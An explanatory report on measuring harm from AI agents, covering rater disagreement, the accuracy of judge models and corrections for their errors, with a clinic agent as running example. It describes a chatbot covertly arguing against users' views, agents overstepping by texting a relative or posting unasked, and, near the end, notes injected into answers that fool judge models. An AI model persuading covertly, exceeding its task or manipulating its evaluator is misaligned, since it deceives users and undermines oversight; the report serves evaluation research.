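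Now suppose the agent notices that a patient's blood test is overdue and texts the patient's daughter, whose number is in the file as an emergency contact. Raters can see what the agent did, but some will call it a helpful reminder and others a breach of privacy. With more data, raters could measure the burden of the extra question, but they might still disagree about whether the text was a harm.

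### Why harmless runs can add up to a harm

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a thousand torturers with one victim each. Each torturer turns a switch on the victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a difference the victim can notice, but by the end the pain is severe. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, yet no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

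A rater who labelled each button press separately would find a thousand harmless acts. Parfit gives two reasons to reject that conclusion. Pain may get worse by too little to notice, in which case each torturer causes a thousand tiny harms that add up to as much as before. And even if unnoticeable harms don't exist, an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

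Shelly Kagan argued in 2011 that such cases must contain noticeable steps. If the victim feels nothing at the first setting and agony at the last, at least one turn in between must make a noticeable difference. If ten of the thousand turns do, each torturer has a 1% chance of doing noticeable harm. Julia Nefsky replied that there may be no such turn, just as no single hair seems to make the difference between bald and not bald.

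If Kagan is right, each run has a small expected harm that a rater could in principle write down, whereas if Nefsky is right, the harm may belong only to the whole set of runs. In practice, labelling run by run fails either way. With a safe-or-unsafe label, each half minute counts as zero, so the total over a million runs is also zero. Asking raters for a number avoids this rounding, but nobody can tell half a minute from a whole one by reading a transcript, and mistaking one for the other in every run would double the total.

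Philosophers also disagree about whether small losses add up morally. T. M. Scanlon, for example, denies that sparing many people a minor inconvenience can justify leaving one person in severe pain. A record of a diffuse harm should therefore give the loss per person and the number of people affected, not only the total loss.

### Comparing groups instead of reading runs

The software company could measure the half minute by giving the extra question to a random half of patients and comparing average times. The number of people it needs in each group is about

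$n = 2 \times 2.8^2 \times (s/d)^2$

where $d$ is the difference to detect, $s$ is the standard deviation of the times, and 2.8 gives an 80% chance of a statistically clear result. If times vary by 10 minutes, then $n = 2 \times 2.8^2 \times (10/0.5)^2$, or about 6,300. The second group shows what would have happened without the question, which no transcript contains.

Totals can help when an experiment isn't possible. If the refusals that physicians reviewed in Utah's prescription pilot were typical, about 87 in every 1,000 requests ended in a needless refusal. The state could compare hospital admissions among refused patients with admissions among similar patients who got their renewals. This would be weaker evidence than an experiment, because the system may refuse people for reasons that also affect their health.

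In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran an experiment of this kind on a chatbot's influence. The participants were 3,160 registered voters from three US states who had already used the researchers' chatbot for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Everyone else used the chatbot without those instructions, and at the end some of them had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

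| | Shift on a three-question scale, in standard deviations (95% interval) | Shift in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) |
| One open conversation | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero on the three-question scale and indistinguishable from zero on the single question. Even with 2,566 people finishing it, the experiment was too small to measure a 1-point shift well. Its standard error was 1.36 points, and an 80% chance of detecting a true 1-point shift would require about 37,000 people.

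Transcript labels would have been a poor substitute for measuring users' opinions. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject. A judge could have flagged the mentions, and Velez and colleagues point out that outside audits could catch such covert arguments because they have to appear in the chatbot's replies. But counting mentions would not have shown how far opinions moved. The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest openings. There was no sign that their opinions shifted more, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest difference.

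Experiments on populations can also miss harms. They measure only the outcomes researchers chose to record, and an average can hide losses to some people behind gains to others. If users repeat the chatbot's arguments to people in the comparison group, views change in both groups and the measured effect shrinks.

If a company pushed 10 million users in the same direction, a shift of one percentage point would change about 100,000 minds. A larger sample wouldn't settle whether this harmed those people, because some observers would say that covert persuasion wrongs anyone it works on, and others that nobody is worse off for reaching a better opinion.

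### What DICES showed about gold labels

Tests of chatbot safety have often used three to five raters per conversation and treated the majority's answer as correct. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected far more ratings to see what this practice hides. They recruited 123 US raters, for a balance of gender, age and ethnic background, to each rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They dropped 19 raters for careless work, which left 104 ratings per conversation.

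The crowd's majority verdict differed from the expert label on 34% of the conversations. In 30% the expert label was "unsafe" and the crowd's was "safe", and in 4% it was the other way round. We can't tell from this who was right. The experts came from the team that writes the rating guidelines, so they may have recognised violations that the crowd missed, or they may have applied the company's rules where most people saw no harm.

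For *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023) had 40 people rate each of 990 conversations. About a quarter of the conversations split the raters nearly evenly, with 15 to 25 votes on each side. A majority vote of three raters would be close to a coin toss on these. If 40% of people would call a reply unsafe, a majority of three randomly chosen raters would still call it unsafe 35% of the time.

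Some raters also disagreed with themselves. Of 19 who took part again four months later, 11 contradicted their earlier answers at least ten times. Ten contradictions is not many for people who answered 25 questions about each of several hundred conversations, but one rater had 3,199.

### Separating strict raters from real differences

A disputed rating can reflect the run, the rater's general strictness, a difference between groups of raters, or chance. A multilevel model estimates all of these together:

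rating = overall average + run + group + rater's strictness + noise

Suppose two pharmacists and two patients rate three of the clinic's runs for harm from 0 to 10.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist A | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Pharmacist B | 1 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Patient C | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Patient D | 4 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Average | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

Patient D gives run 3 a score of 9. The overall average is 4. Run 3 scores 2 points above that average, patients score 1 point above it, and D is 1 point stricter than the average patient. These add up to 8, so the remaining point is noise.

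With so few ratings, D's apparent strictness may itself be partly noise, so the model shrinks it:

estimated strictness = observed strictness × $\dfrac{V_r}{V_r + V_e / n}$

where $V_r$ is the variance in strictness between raters, $V_e$ is the variance of the noise and $n$ is the number of runs the person rated. If both variances are 1, D's extra point shrinks to 0.75. After 100 runs it would shrink only to 0.99. The 2-point gap between patients and pharmacists is less certain, because with two people in each group its standard error is about 1.2. More runs would help only a little. The clinic would need more patients and pharmacists.

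In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) fitted models of this kind to the ratings of all 1,340 conversations in the two sets. Their simplest model implies that differences between conversations account for about 32% of the variation in ratings and differences in raters' strictness for about 28%, so who rated a conversation mattered almost as much as what was in it. The remaining 40% includes individual raters' reactions to particular subjects, so it isn't all error.

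Groups of raters can also react differently to a particular subject. In one conversation, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replies cheerfully. The reply was called unsafe by 36% of the 25 White raters and 70% of the 23 Black raters. The history of lynching in the United States is a good reason to think this gap is real, although Homan and colleagues chose the case as an illustration and a few of 350 conversations would show a gap that large by chance. A model that gives each group a single level of strictness would miss it, so the model needs a term that lets the gap between groups vary with the content.

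Broad categories such as ethnicity and gender may not be the best way to group raters. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) fits a similar model to data from 1,416 raters and 66 items. In its severity results, the average differences between ethnic groups and between women and men are all compatible with zero, but one of its measures of cultural values is clearly associated with the ratings.

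### When averaging helps

If the disagreement is mostly noise and strictness, adding raters helps a great deal. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, had outsiders read 200 conversations about what film to watch and rate 18 qualities, such as accuracy and rapport. As in the studies of hospital deaths, reliability is the share of the variation that reflects real differences. If one rating has reliability $r$, the average of $k$ ratings has reliability

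$R = \dfrac{kr}{1 + (k - 1)r}$

A single rating had poor reliability on every quality, from 0.12 for how human the recommender seemed to 0.30 for accuracy. Averaging about five ratings raised reliability to 0.41 for humanness and 0.69 for accuracy. By the Spearman-Brown formula, reaching 0.75 would take 22 raters for humanness and 7 for accuracy.

Müller and colleagues also report a simpler calculation in which reliability is exactly zero for 17 of the 18 qualities, which they attribute to some raters being stricter than others. However, if raters receive conversations at random, the two methods should give similar results for a single rating. The zeros more likely come from a problem fitting the simpler model.

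The same arithmetic applies to harm as to film recommendations, though the subjects are very different. As with hospital reviewers, averaging can't remove a shared bias, and these raters seem to have had one, since their scores for many supposedly separate qualities followed a single overall impression. Averaging also doesn't resolve a real dispute. In the lynching conversation, 61 of the 104 raters (59%) called the reply unsafe. Another thousand raters would make that percentage more precise, but it still wouldn't show the gap between Black and White raters.

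### Four ways to record a dispute

Suppose 12 pharmacists and 8 patients judge the text to the daughter. Two of the pharmacists and seven of the patients call it harmful.

| Method | Label | What the label leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Harmless, by 11 to 9 | How close the vote was |
| Expert ruling | Whatever the senior pharmacist decides | What patients think |
| Full distribution | 45% say harmful | Who the 45% are |
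| Labels by affected group | 17% of pharmacists and 88% of patients say harmful | A single answer |

Recent tests of agents mostly use one of the first two methods, or drop the disputed cases. In *AURA-Eval*, a panel of judge models votes on each action, and the headline results leave out any action without a majority. *LPS-Bench* scores its automatic judge only on runs where both human raters agreed. For *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, two professionals from the internet industry labelled the actions of phone agents, and a third expert ruled on the cases they flagged as uncertain. Before that ruling, the two agreed on 85% of the 40 borderline cases. In *AgentAuditor*, by contrast, experts judged ambiguous records by both a strict and a lenient standard.

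Researchers have studied disagreement about harm more closely for text and images than for agents. *PluriHarms* (2026) collected ratings from 100 people on each of 150 prompts and measured both how harmful people found each prompt and how much they agreed. People's education and their experience of toxic behaviour helped explain who disagreed about what. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) asked raters to score how harmful they found each generated image and, separately, how harmful they thought other people would find it. Both ideas would transfer to agents. For example, a pharmacist might not mind an agent texting a relative but still expect patients to mind.

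### Does a label have to give one answer?

Some uses of labels need a single verdict. Software that screens the agent's messages has to either send or hold each one, and the clinic has to decide whether to apologise to the patient. Anyone calculating a harm rate also has to decide which runs count as harmful.

But the clinic can keep the full distribution of ratings and derive a verdict from it when it needs one. It could hold back any message that at least 30% of patients would call harmful, and change the threshold later without collecting new labels. However, it could also choose the threshold that makes its agent look best. With all 20 raters pooled, the text counts as harmful at a threshold of 40% but not at 50%. The clinic should therefore choose the threshold, and whose votes count, before it sees the results.

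A better argument for a single verdict is that some disagreement is error, and there is no reason to preserve error. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three sources of disagreement: raters may misunderstand the task, the instructions may be ambiguous, or people may hold different values. Better training helps with misunderstandings and clearer instructions help with ambiguity, but differences in values call for deliberation about whose view should count.

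To tell them apart, they fit simple rules that predict each person's labels from a conversation's content, then compare the rules. In the DICES data, some raters marked a conversation as unsafe because of what the user wrote, although the task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. Others disagreed about whether it is safe for a chatbot to change the subject when a user writes something offensive, which the instructions didn't settle. But Oesterling and colleagues seem to have included all 123 raters, so some of the apparent misunderstandings may come from the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed for careless work.

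All three sources could affect the clinic's labels. One rater might blame the agent for a mistake in the patient's file. Two others might disagree because nobody has told them whether an unsent order counts. A patient and a pharmacist who understand the text message to the daughter equally well may still disagree about how much privacy matters. Rewriting the instructions to favour one of them would only hide that disagreement.

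The main argument for keeping raters' disagreement in the label is that the people harmed may be a minority. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) warns that a majority vote can erase minority views and mismeasure harm to the people most exposed to it. Suppose an action harms 10% of the population, and all of them recognise the harm but nobody else does. A random panel of three raters, deciding by majority vote, will call the action harmless 97% of the time. A larger panel will make this mistake even more often, because it is less likely to contain a majority from the harmed group.

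One remedy is to label a run harmful if any group objects to it. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding rules distinctive of underrepresented groups to the rules that predict the majority's labels, so that the combined set covers what any group considers harmful. This protects minorities but can produce many false alarms. If ten groups each wrongly flag 5% of harmless runs, independently of one another, together they flag about 40%. Members of the same group also disagree. Seven of the 23 Black raters did not call the lynching reply unsafe, so a single label for the group would misrepresent those seven.

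People affected by an action don't necessarily know its likely consequences. A patient may not know how much a missed blood test raises the risk of a bleed, and a pharmacist may not know how much a patient minds a relative finding out about the treatment. It seems best to let pharmacists estimate the probabilities and patients judge how bad each outcome would be. For the text to the daughter, asking this patient whether the agent may contact relatives would be simpler than polling a panel of patients.

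## How accurate are language models as judges, and what harm rate do their labels support?

Few organisations can afford to have people read every run, so most harm labels come from judge models. At the clinic, a judge model might read a thousand runs and flag 50 of them. The true harm rate may be higher or lower than 5%, depending on how often the judge flags harmless runs and how often it misses harmful ones.

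A typical judge works like this:

1. It receives the record of the run, with the user's request, the agent's tool calls and the tools' replies.
2. It receives a definition of harm, which may be a general list of risks or a rubric written for the task.
3. It cites the steps that support its conclusion, so that a person can check them.
4. It gives a verdict of safe or unsafe, or a score that a threshold turns into one.

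A judge can search the record instead of reading it from start to finish. In *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, the judge, Claude Sonnet 5, searches the run for evidence of a violation and opens individual tool calls with the steps around them, using at most 30 lookups. This makes long runs manageable, but the judge may never open a step that matters to the verdict.

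The instructions can matter as much as the model. In *trajectory-judge*, a small model that saw only the request and the final reply could not detect four kinds of planted fault. When the same model had to check each step, it caught every such fault and flagged none of 100 faultless runs.

### From short records to whole runs

An early test of judges came from Yuan, He and colleagues (2024), in *R-Judge*. They gave 11 language models 569 records of agents at work, averaging fewer than three rounds of action, and asked for an analysis followed by a label. GPT-4o did best, with an F1 score of 74.5%, and most of the others did no better than random labels. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are right:

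F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On *ATBench*, Li and colleagues report precision of 68.5% and recall of 87.1% for GPT-5.4, which gives an F1 of 76.7%. Half of the runs are unsafe, so a judge that flagged every run would have an F1 of 66%.

F1 also depends on how common harm is. *Agent Safety From Within* lists five public test sets in which 41% to 53% of runs are unsafe. If GPT-5.4 kept its *ATBench* recall and false alarm rate in a clinic where 1% of runs are harmful, only about 2% of its flags would be correct, and its F1 would be about 4%.

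OS-Harm, the set of 150 desktop runs that people labelled, has its own judge, which uses GPT-4.1. Setia and colleagues reproduced its published results exactly:

| | Judge flagged | Judge cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, according to people | 39 | 22 | 61 |
| Harmless, according to people | 2 | 87 | 89 |

The OS-Harm judge catches 64% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 2.2% of the safe ones. In 30 of the 39 runs that both the judge and the human flagged (77%), they named the same step. Its F1 is 76.5%, almost the same as GPT-5.4's on *ATBench*, but GPT-5.4 misses few harmful runs and flags about 40% of the safe ones. F1 alone is therefore a poor guide to which judge a clinic should use.

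The 64% is also weak evidence of how often the judge catches accidents. In 41 of the 61 harmful runs, the user had asked for something harmful. Only 8 involved misbehaviour by the agent itself, as in the warfarin run, and the judge caught 5 of those. With so few cases, its true recall for such runs could be anywhere from about 31% to 86%.

### Longer runs, accidents and unfinished runs

The runs in *HINTBench* average 24 steps and involve no attacker, so any harm is accidental, resulting from mistakes such as a skipped check or a misread reply. The first two columns below are calculated from the published scores for its 536 synthetic runs. The last column is an F1 score for identifying which of five types of mistake occurred and locating it to within three steps.

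| | Harmful runs caught | Harmless runs flagged | Finding the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | about 94% | about 11% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88% | 24% | 46% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 40% | 44% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best overall detection score of the 13 models tested. It came fairly close to people at recognising that something was wrong, but not at identifying what was wrong. This makes the agent harder for the clinic to fix and a correct verdict less trustworthy, because the judge may have flagged a bad run for the wrong reason. Extra reasoning didn't help consistently. GPT-5.5's detection score, averaged over safe and unsafe runs, fell from 73% at its lowest reasoning setting to 69% at its highest.

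These runs are also clearer than many real ones. Three annotators reviewed 1,147 candidate runs and all agreed on 71% of them. *HINTBench* kept only the runs that all three accepted. We don't know how well judges do on the disputed runs.

A judge meant to prevent harm has to decide before the run is over. *HINTBench* tested this by cutting off each unsafe run just after its first risky step and mixing these with the beginnings of safe runs. GPT-5.5 did best, but the scores imply that it caught only 45% of the risky runs and flagged 13% of the safe ones. The judge could see the risky step but not what followed, which often makes a mistake easier to recognise. The record of the halted warfarin run has the same gap, since it contains nothing after the cancellation that would show it was a mistake.

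Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceSafe*, also tested judges on unfinished runs. They took successful runs, planted one of 12 kinds of fault in a single step and cut the run there. When they asked for a simple verdict of safe or unsafe, most general-purpose models flagged nearly everything. Qwen3-14B, for example, caught 88% of the faults on average but cleared only 14% of the faultless runs. When it had to choose between four broad kinds of risk and "benign", it classified 83% of the faulty runs correctly and cleared 84% of the faultless ones. (The published average for the simple verdict is 82%, not 88%, apparently because it includes the faultless runs.)

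But a more specific question doesn't reliably fix the problem. With the same change, GPT-5.4 mini correctly cleared 41% of the faultless runs instead of 24%, but its accuracy on the faulty ones fell from 78% to 67%. Some of the planted faults, such as a missing data type in a tool's description, are also unlikely to hurt anyone, so the test measures something broader than harm.

Chen and colleagues found that accuracy did not fall as runs grew longer, and was higher with 15 or more steps than with five. They suggest this is because a long run contains more behaviour relative to the tool descriptions, which are fixed. Wang and Gao (2026), in *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security*, found lower scores on longer runs. They compared four general language models with Jev, a "decision model" that answers set questions with probabilities and writes no text. The table gives recall and the false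 alarm rate that their figures imply, counting only runs where the judge returned a valid verdict.

| Collection | Median steps | GLM-5.2: recall, false alarms | Jev: recall, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 3 | 88%, 1% | 85%, 8% |
| *ATBench*, earlier release | 5 | 77%, 2% | 99%, 12% |
| Part of *TraceSafe* | 8 | 60%, 4% | 64%, 25% |
| MCPHunt | 12 | 31%, 2% | 69%, 17% |

GLM-5.2's recall falls steadily down the table, but the collections also differ in the kind of harm they contain. MCPHunt covers leaks of sensitive data, such as passwords, from one service to another, which may be hard to follow in a run of any length. On R-Judge, GLM-5.2's F1 was 93.4%, nearly 20 points above GPT-4o's in 2024. Judges have become much better at assessing short records, although newer models may have seen the R-Judge records in training.

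### Where accuracy stands in late 2026

Judge models released since the summer of 2026 agree with people on about nine runs in ten. *BARC-Bench* (2026) gives agents harmless-sounding requests that can have risky consequences. Its judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads the run, the final state of the environment and a rubric for the task. The judge agreed with the majority of three reviewers on 90% of 300 runs by Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, while pairs of reviewers agreed with each other 93.3% of the time.

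But the reviewers could see the judge's verdicts. The published figures imply that the judge disagreed with the majority of reviewers in 30 runs, and that one reviewer sided with the judge in 25 of them. Those 25 runs may have been hard to judge, or some reviewers may have deferred to the verdict they saw.

Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well in *DailySafe* (2026), matching manually checked safety labels on 269 of 300 everyday conversations that involved images but no tool use. Judges seem to do better when they have a reference answer to compare with. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), which tests how AI systems for robots respond to danger, gave reference answers to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 as judges. Experts had failed 51 responses to longer scenarios, and each judge passed only 3 of them.

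The software around the judge also affects its accuracy. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tests whether judges can tell if long computer tasks succeeded. GPT-5.5 averaged 68.6% accuracy over successful and failed runs with a direct prompt and 80.9% when it worked as an agent in OpenAI's Codex. Claude Opus 4.7 passed one run in which the agent had posted to an all-staff channel without being asked, while GPT-5.5 rejected the same run.

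Two judges can each agree with people 90% of the time and still make very different errors. If 20% of runs are harmful, a judge that misses half of them and never raises a false alarm reaches 90% agreement, and so does a judge that catches every harmful run but flags one in eight of the harmless ones. The *BARC-Bench* and *DailySafe* figures don't separate misses from false alarms, so nobody can use them to correct a harm rate for the judge's errors.

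### Recognising a danger in the abstract

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, studied why a model might miss a danger it can otherwise identify. They collected 328 risky runs with emulated tools and used each one in three ways. First, a model classified a short summary as risky or not, for example "an agent deleted files without checking whether they mattered". Then it judged the full record. Finally, it took over as the agent just before the risky step.

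The models recognised more than 98% of the dangers in the summaries, and between 60% and 88% in the full records. When they acted as agents, their behaviour was completely safe in only 5% to 26% of cases. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

All 328 runs were risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would have had a perfect score on the first two tests. The models may have been more likely to answer "yes" to a one-sentence summary than to a long record, whether or not they understood either. The summaries also made the danger easier to recognize. Nearly anyone would see it in "the agent cancelled a blood test for a patient on warfarin without checking whether it was a duplicate", but it is harder to find that mistake in 80 steps of routine clinic work.

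*TRACE* (2026) describes a similar missed harm. A user asked the agent to speed up a slow assembly line, and the agent looked up the settings and did so. The paper's method, which condenses long records for a safety classifier, passed the run because it contained no planted instruction, permission problem or strange reply. A judge would need to know something about machines to recognize that speeding up the line was hazardous.

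Judges also tend to accept the explanation given in the record. Setia and colleagues examined 31 harms that their record-reading judge had missed, and found that it had excused 27 of them as authorised, instructed or routine. "As instructed" appeared in about half of the misses and in at most one of the 35 harms it caught. In a small experiment, they added wording that authorised the work but left the agent's command and its effect unchanged. The judge caught the harm in four of six runs without the wording and in one of six with it. Six runs are too few to rule out chance, but the result is worrying for the clinic, where the second booking is recorded as a duplicate.

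### Errors that judges and labels share

If the clinic uses the same model as agent and judge, the judge may make the same mistake about the duplicate. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that this won't always happen, since their models recognised many more of the risky steps in a record than they avoided as agents. They used this gap to build a checker from the agent's own model, and added a step to summarise the run first. With GPT-4o, the share of completely safe behaviour rose from 9% to 72%. But a checker can't correct a false belief if nothing in the record contradicts it.

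Adding a second judge is of limited help because the two judges tend to miss the same harms. On OS-Harm, Setia and colleagues' record and state judges had 14 misses in common out of 61 harms, even though they looked at different evidence. If their misses had been unrelated, they would have had only about 7 in common.

The choice of models can also decide a vote. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), five OpenAI models looked for the mistake in 60 failed runs. GPT-5.5 and o3 belonged to a loose group that answered "no mistake" more often and, when they did find a mistake, placed it later. A panel with a majority from that group would have been more lenient.

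Reference labels also contain errors, and when harm is rare, a few of them can make a good judge look bad. In a set of 1,000 runs with 20 harmful ones, human raters might find all 20 but also mark 1% of the harmless runs, about 10, as harmful. A perfect judge would then appear to miss 10 of 30 harmful runs, for a recall of 67%. Errors can also make a judge look better than it is, if the raters and the judge miss the same harms.

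Researchers who disagree with a test's labels sometimes replace them. Wang and Gao relabeled *TraceSafe* and MCPHunt so that an agent that resisted an attack no longer counted as unsafe. This change makes sense, but scores that different papers report for the same test may not be comparable as a result.

### From flags to a harm rate

Judges flag some harmful runs and some harmless ones, so

flagged share = $h \times R + (1 - h) \times F$

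where $h$ is the true share of harmful runs, $R$ is recall and $F$ is the false alarm rate. Solving for $h$ gives a correction that epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen formula:

$h = \dfrac{\text{flagged share} - F}{R - F}$

With the OS-Harm judge's recall of 64% and false alarm rate of 2.2%:

| Flagged | Corrected harm rate |
|---|---|
| 2% | Below zero, so no measurable harm |
| 5% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 12.6% |

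When the judge flags 2% of runs, false alarms alone would explain all the flags. The judge can't detect harm this rare, so some runs may still have been harmful. When it flags 10%, the corrected rate is higher than the flagged share because missed harmful runs outnumber false alarms.

The corrected rates are less precise than they look. The false alarm rate comes from 2 mistakes in 89 harmless runs, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.6% to 7.8%. If 5% of runs are flagged, the harm rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 7%. The clinic would need about 19,000 known harmless runs to estimate a 2% false alarm rate to within 0.2 percentage points.

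Without a correction, a judge can give nearly the right harm rate if its missed harms and false alarms cancel. In *CompanionSafe* (2026), a test of AI companions, Claude Sonnet 5 called 18.7% of the dialogues unsafe and people called 17.3% unsafe. This close match is reassuring for similar dialogues, but if harm were much rarer, the judge would miss fewer harms and raise about as many false alarms, so the errors would no longer cancel.

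The correction fails if the judge's error rates are different in the new setting, as Wang and Gao's results illustrate. Suppose someone measured GLM-5.2's recall (88%) and false alarm rate (under 1%) on R-Judge, then used those rates to estimate the share of harmful runs in MCPHunt from the model's flags. It flagged about 8.1% of the MCPHunt runs, which the formula corrects to 8.4%. According to the reference labels, about 21% were harmful. The false alarm rate had hardly changed, but recall had dropped to 31%, and no one could have detected the drop from the flags alone.

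Comparing agents by a judge's labels is risky because the judge may miss more of one agent's mistakes than another's. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), which is about task success rather than harm, reports that judge errors on 10% to 15% of runs can substantially change how agents rank.

The safest remedy is to check the judge on the clinic's own runs. Pharmacists would review a random sample of the flagged runs and another of the cleared runs. The harm rate is then

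$h$ = flagged share × share of flagged runs that are harmful + cleared share × share of cleared runs that are harmful

If the judge flags 50 of 1,000 runs and 60% of the sampled flags are right, the flagged runs contribute 3 percentage points to the estimated harm rate. If 2 of 200 sampled cleared runs are harmful, the cleared runs contribute 0.95 × 1%, or about 1 point, for a total of about 4%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the cleared runs, because 2 harmful runs in 200 are compatible with a true share from 0.3% to 3.6%. The clinic should therefore spend most of its reviewing time on cleared runs.

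### Runs without a verdict

Now suppose that reviewers find 30 of 1,000 runs harmful and 900 harmless, and cannot decide about the other 70. There are three common ways to report this:

| Treatment of the 70 | Harm rate | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as safe | 3% | None of them was harmful |
| Leave them out | 3.2% (30 of 930) | They were harmful as often as the rest |
| Report the range | 3% to 10% | Nothing |

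The first two figures could both be far too low, so their similarity is not evidence that the choice is unimportant. Undetermined runs are probably harmful more often than the rest, because they are often runs that somebody halted or that had unusual effects.

Missing verdicts can badly distort an estimated harm rate. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the judges that Wang and Gao tested, returned a valid verdict on only 151 of 500 *ATBench* runs, half of which were unsafe. It was right on 98.7% of those 151, but the published figures imply that only 16 of them were unsafe, so about two thirds of the runs without a verdict were unsafe. Because it flagged 14 runs, the estimated harm rate is 3% if missing verdicts count as safe, 9% if they are left out, and 73% if they count as unsafe. The range from 3% to 73% contains the true rate of 50% but is too wide to be useful.

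Papers differ in how they handle runs that the judge leaves undecided. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* excludes these runs from its rate but tracks how many runs it judged. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a test of agents on long tasks, reports an "indeterminate rate" separately. Setia and colleagues treat an abstention as a missing verdict, not as "no harm", and give the share of runs judged next to every recall figure. Readers can work out the range from any of these.

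More evidence can narrow the range. If a senior pharmacist examines a random 20 of the 70 runs more closely and finds 8 harmful, the best estimate for all 70 is 28, and the overall rate is 5.8%. With a sample this small, the rate could still be from 4.5% to 7.3%. This works only if closer examination can show whether a run was harmful. It may not for the warfarin run, and the range has to allow for runs like that being either harmful or harmless.

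### When should a person look?

A clinic also needs a rule for sending runs to a pharmacist. Let $p$ be the probability that a run is harmful, $C_m$ the cost of missing a harmful run and $C_f$ the cost of reviewing a harmless one. Skipping the review has an expected cost of $p \times C_m$, and doing it has an expected cost of $(1 - p) \times C_f$. Reviewing is therefore worthwhile if

$p > \dfrac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$

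If a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless review, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. Pharmacists also overlook harm, and if they recognise only 80% of the harmful runs they read, a review prevents only 80% of that harm on average, and the threshold rises to 1/41, or about 2.4%.

A judge's verdict raises or lowers $p$ from the overall harm rate. If 1% of runs are harmful and the judge has the OS-Harm judge's error rates, a flagged run has about a 22% chance of being harmful and a cleared run about 0.4%. With a threshold of 2%, pharmacists should read the flagged runs and skip the others, apart from the random sample used to check the judge. But if missing a harmful run is 1,000 times as bad as reviewing a run, the threshold is 0.1%, and they should read every run, using the judge's verdicts only to decide which to read first.

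The harm from a missed error also differs from run to run. Wrongly cancelling a blood test for a patient on warfarin could lead to a fatal bleed, while a mistake in a vitamin order would probably take only a phone call to fix. The clinic should therefore send the warfarin run to a pharmacist at a much lower probability of harm, and an "undetermined" verdict would be more than enough reason to send it.

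A cheap judge can handle the first pass if its probabilities are reliable. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) had Jev or a similar model judge every item and sent the items it was least certain about to Claude Opus 5.5. On one test that compares pairs of answers, sending 17% of the items to Opus matched the accuracy of using Opus alone. On a harder test, where the judge must work out which answer is correct, sending 60% still left accuracy two points lower. Both tests compared written answers rather than judging harm. Also, a probability that is accurate when half the cases are positive may be far too high when 1% are.

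Cheap judges can also be easier to fool. Subramanian inserted a note addressed to the evaluator into the worse of two answers. The note reversed 23% of Jev's correct verdicts and 49% of another decision model's, but at most 2.3% for the Claude and GPT judges. An agent writes much of the record that its judge reads, and some of the rest comes from web pages and emails that anyone could have written. The clinic should therefore run a test like this before it lets a cheap judge clear runs without further review.
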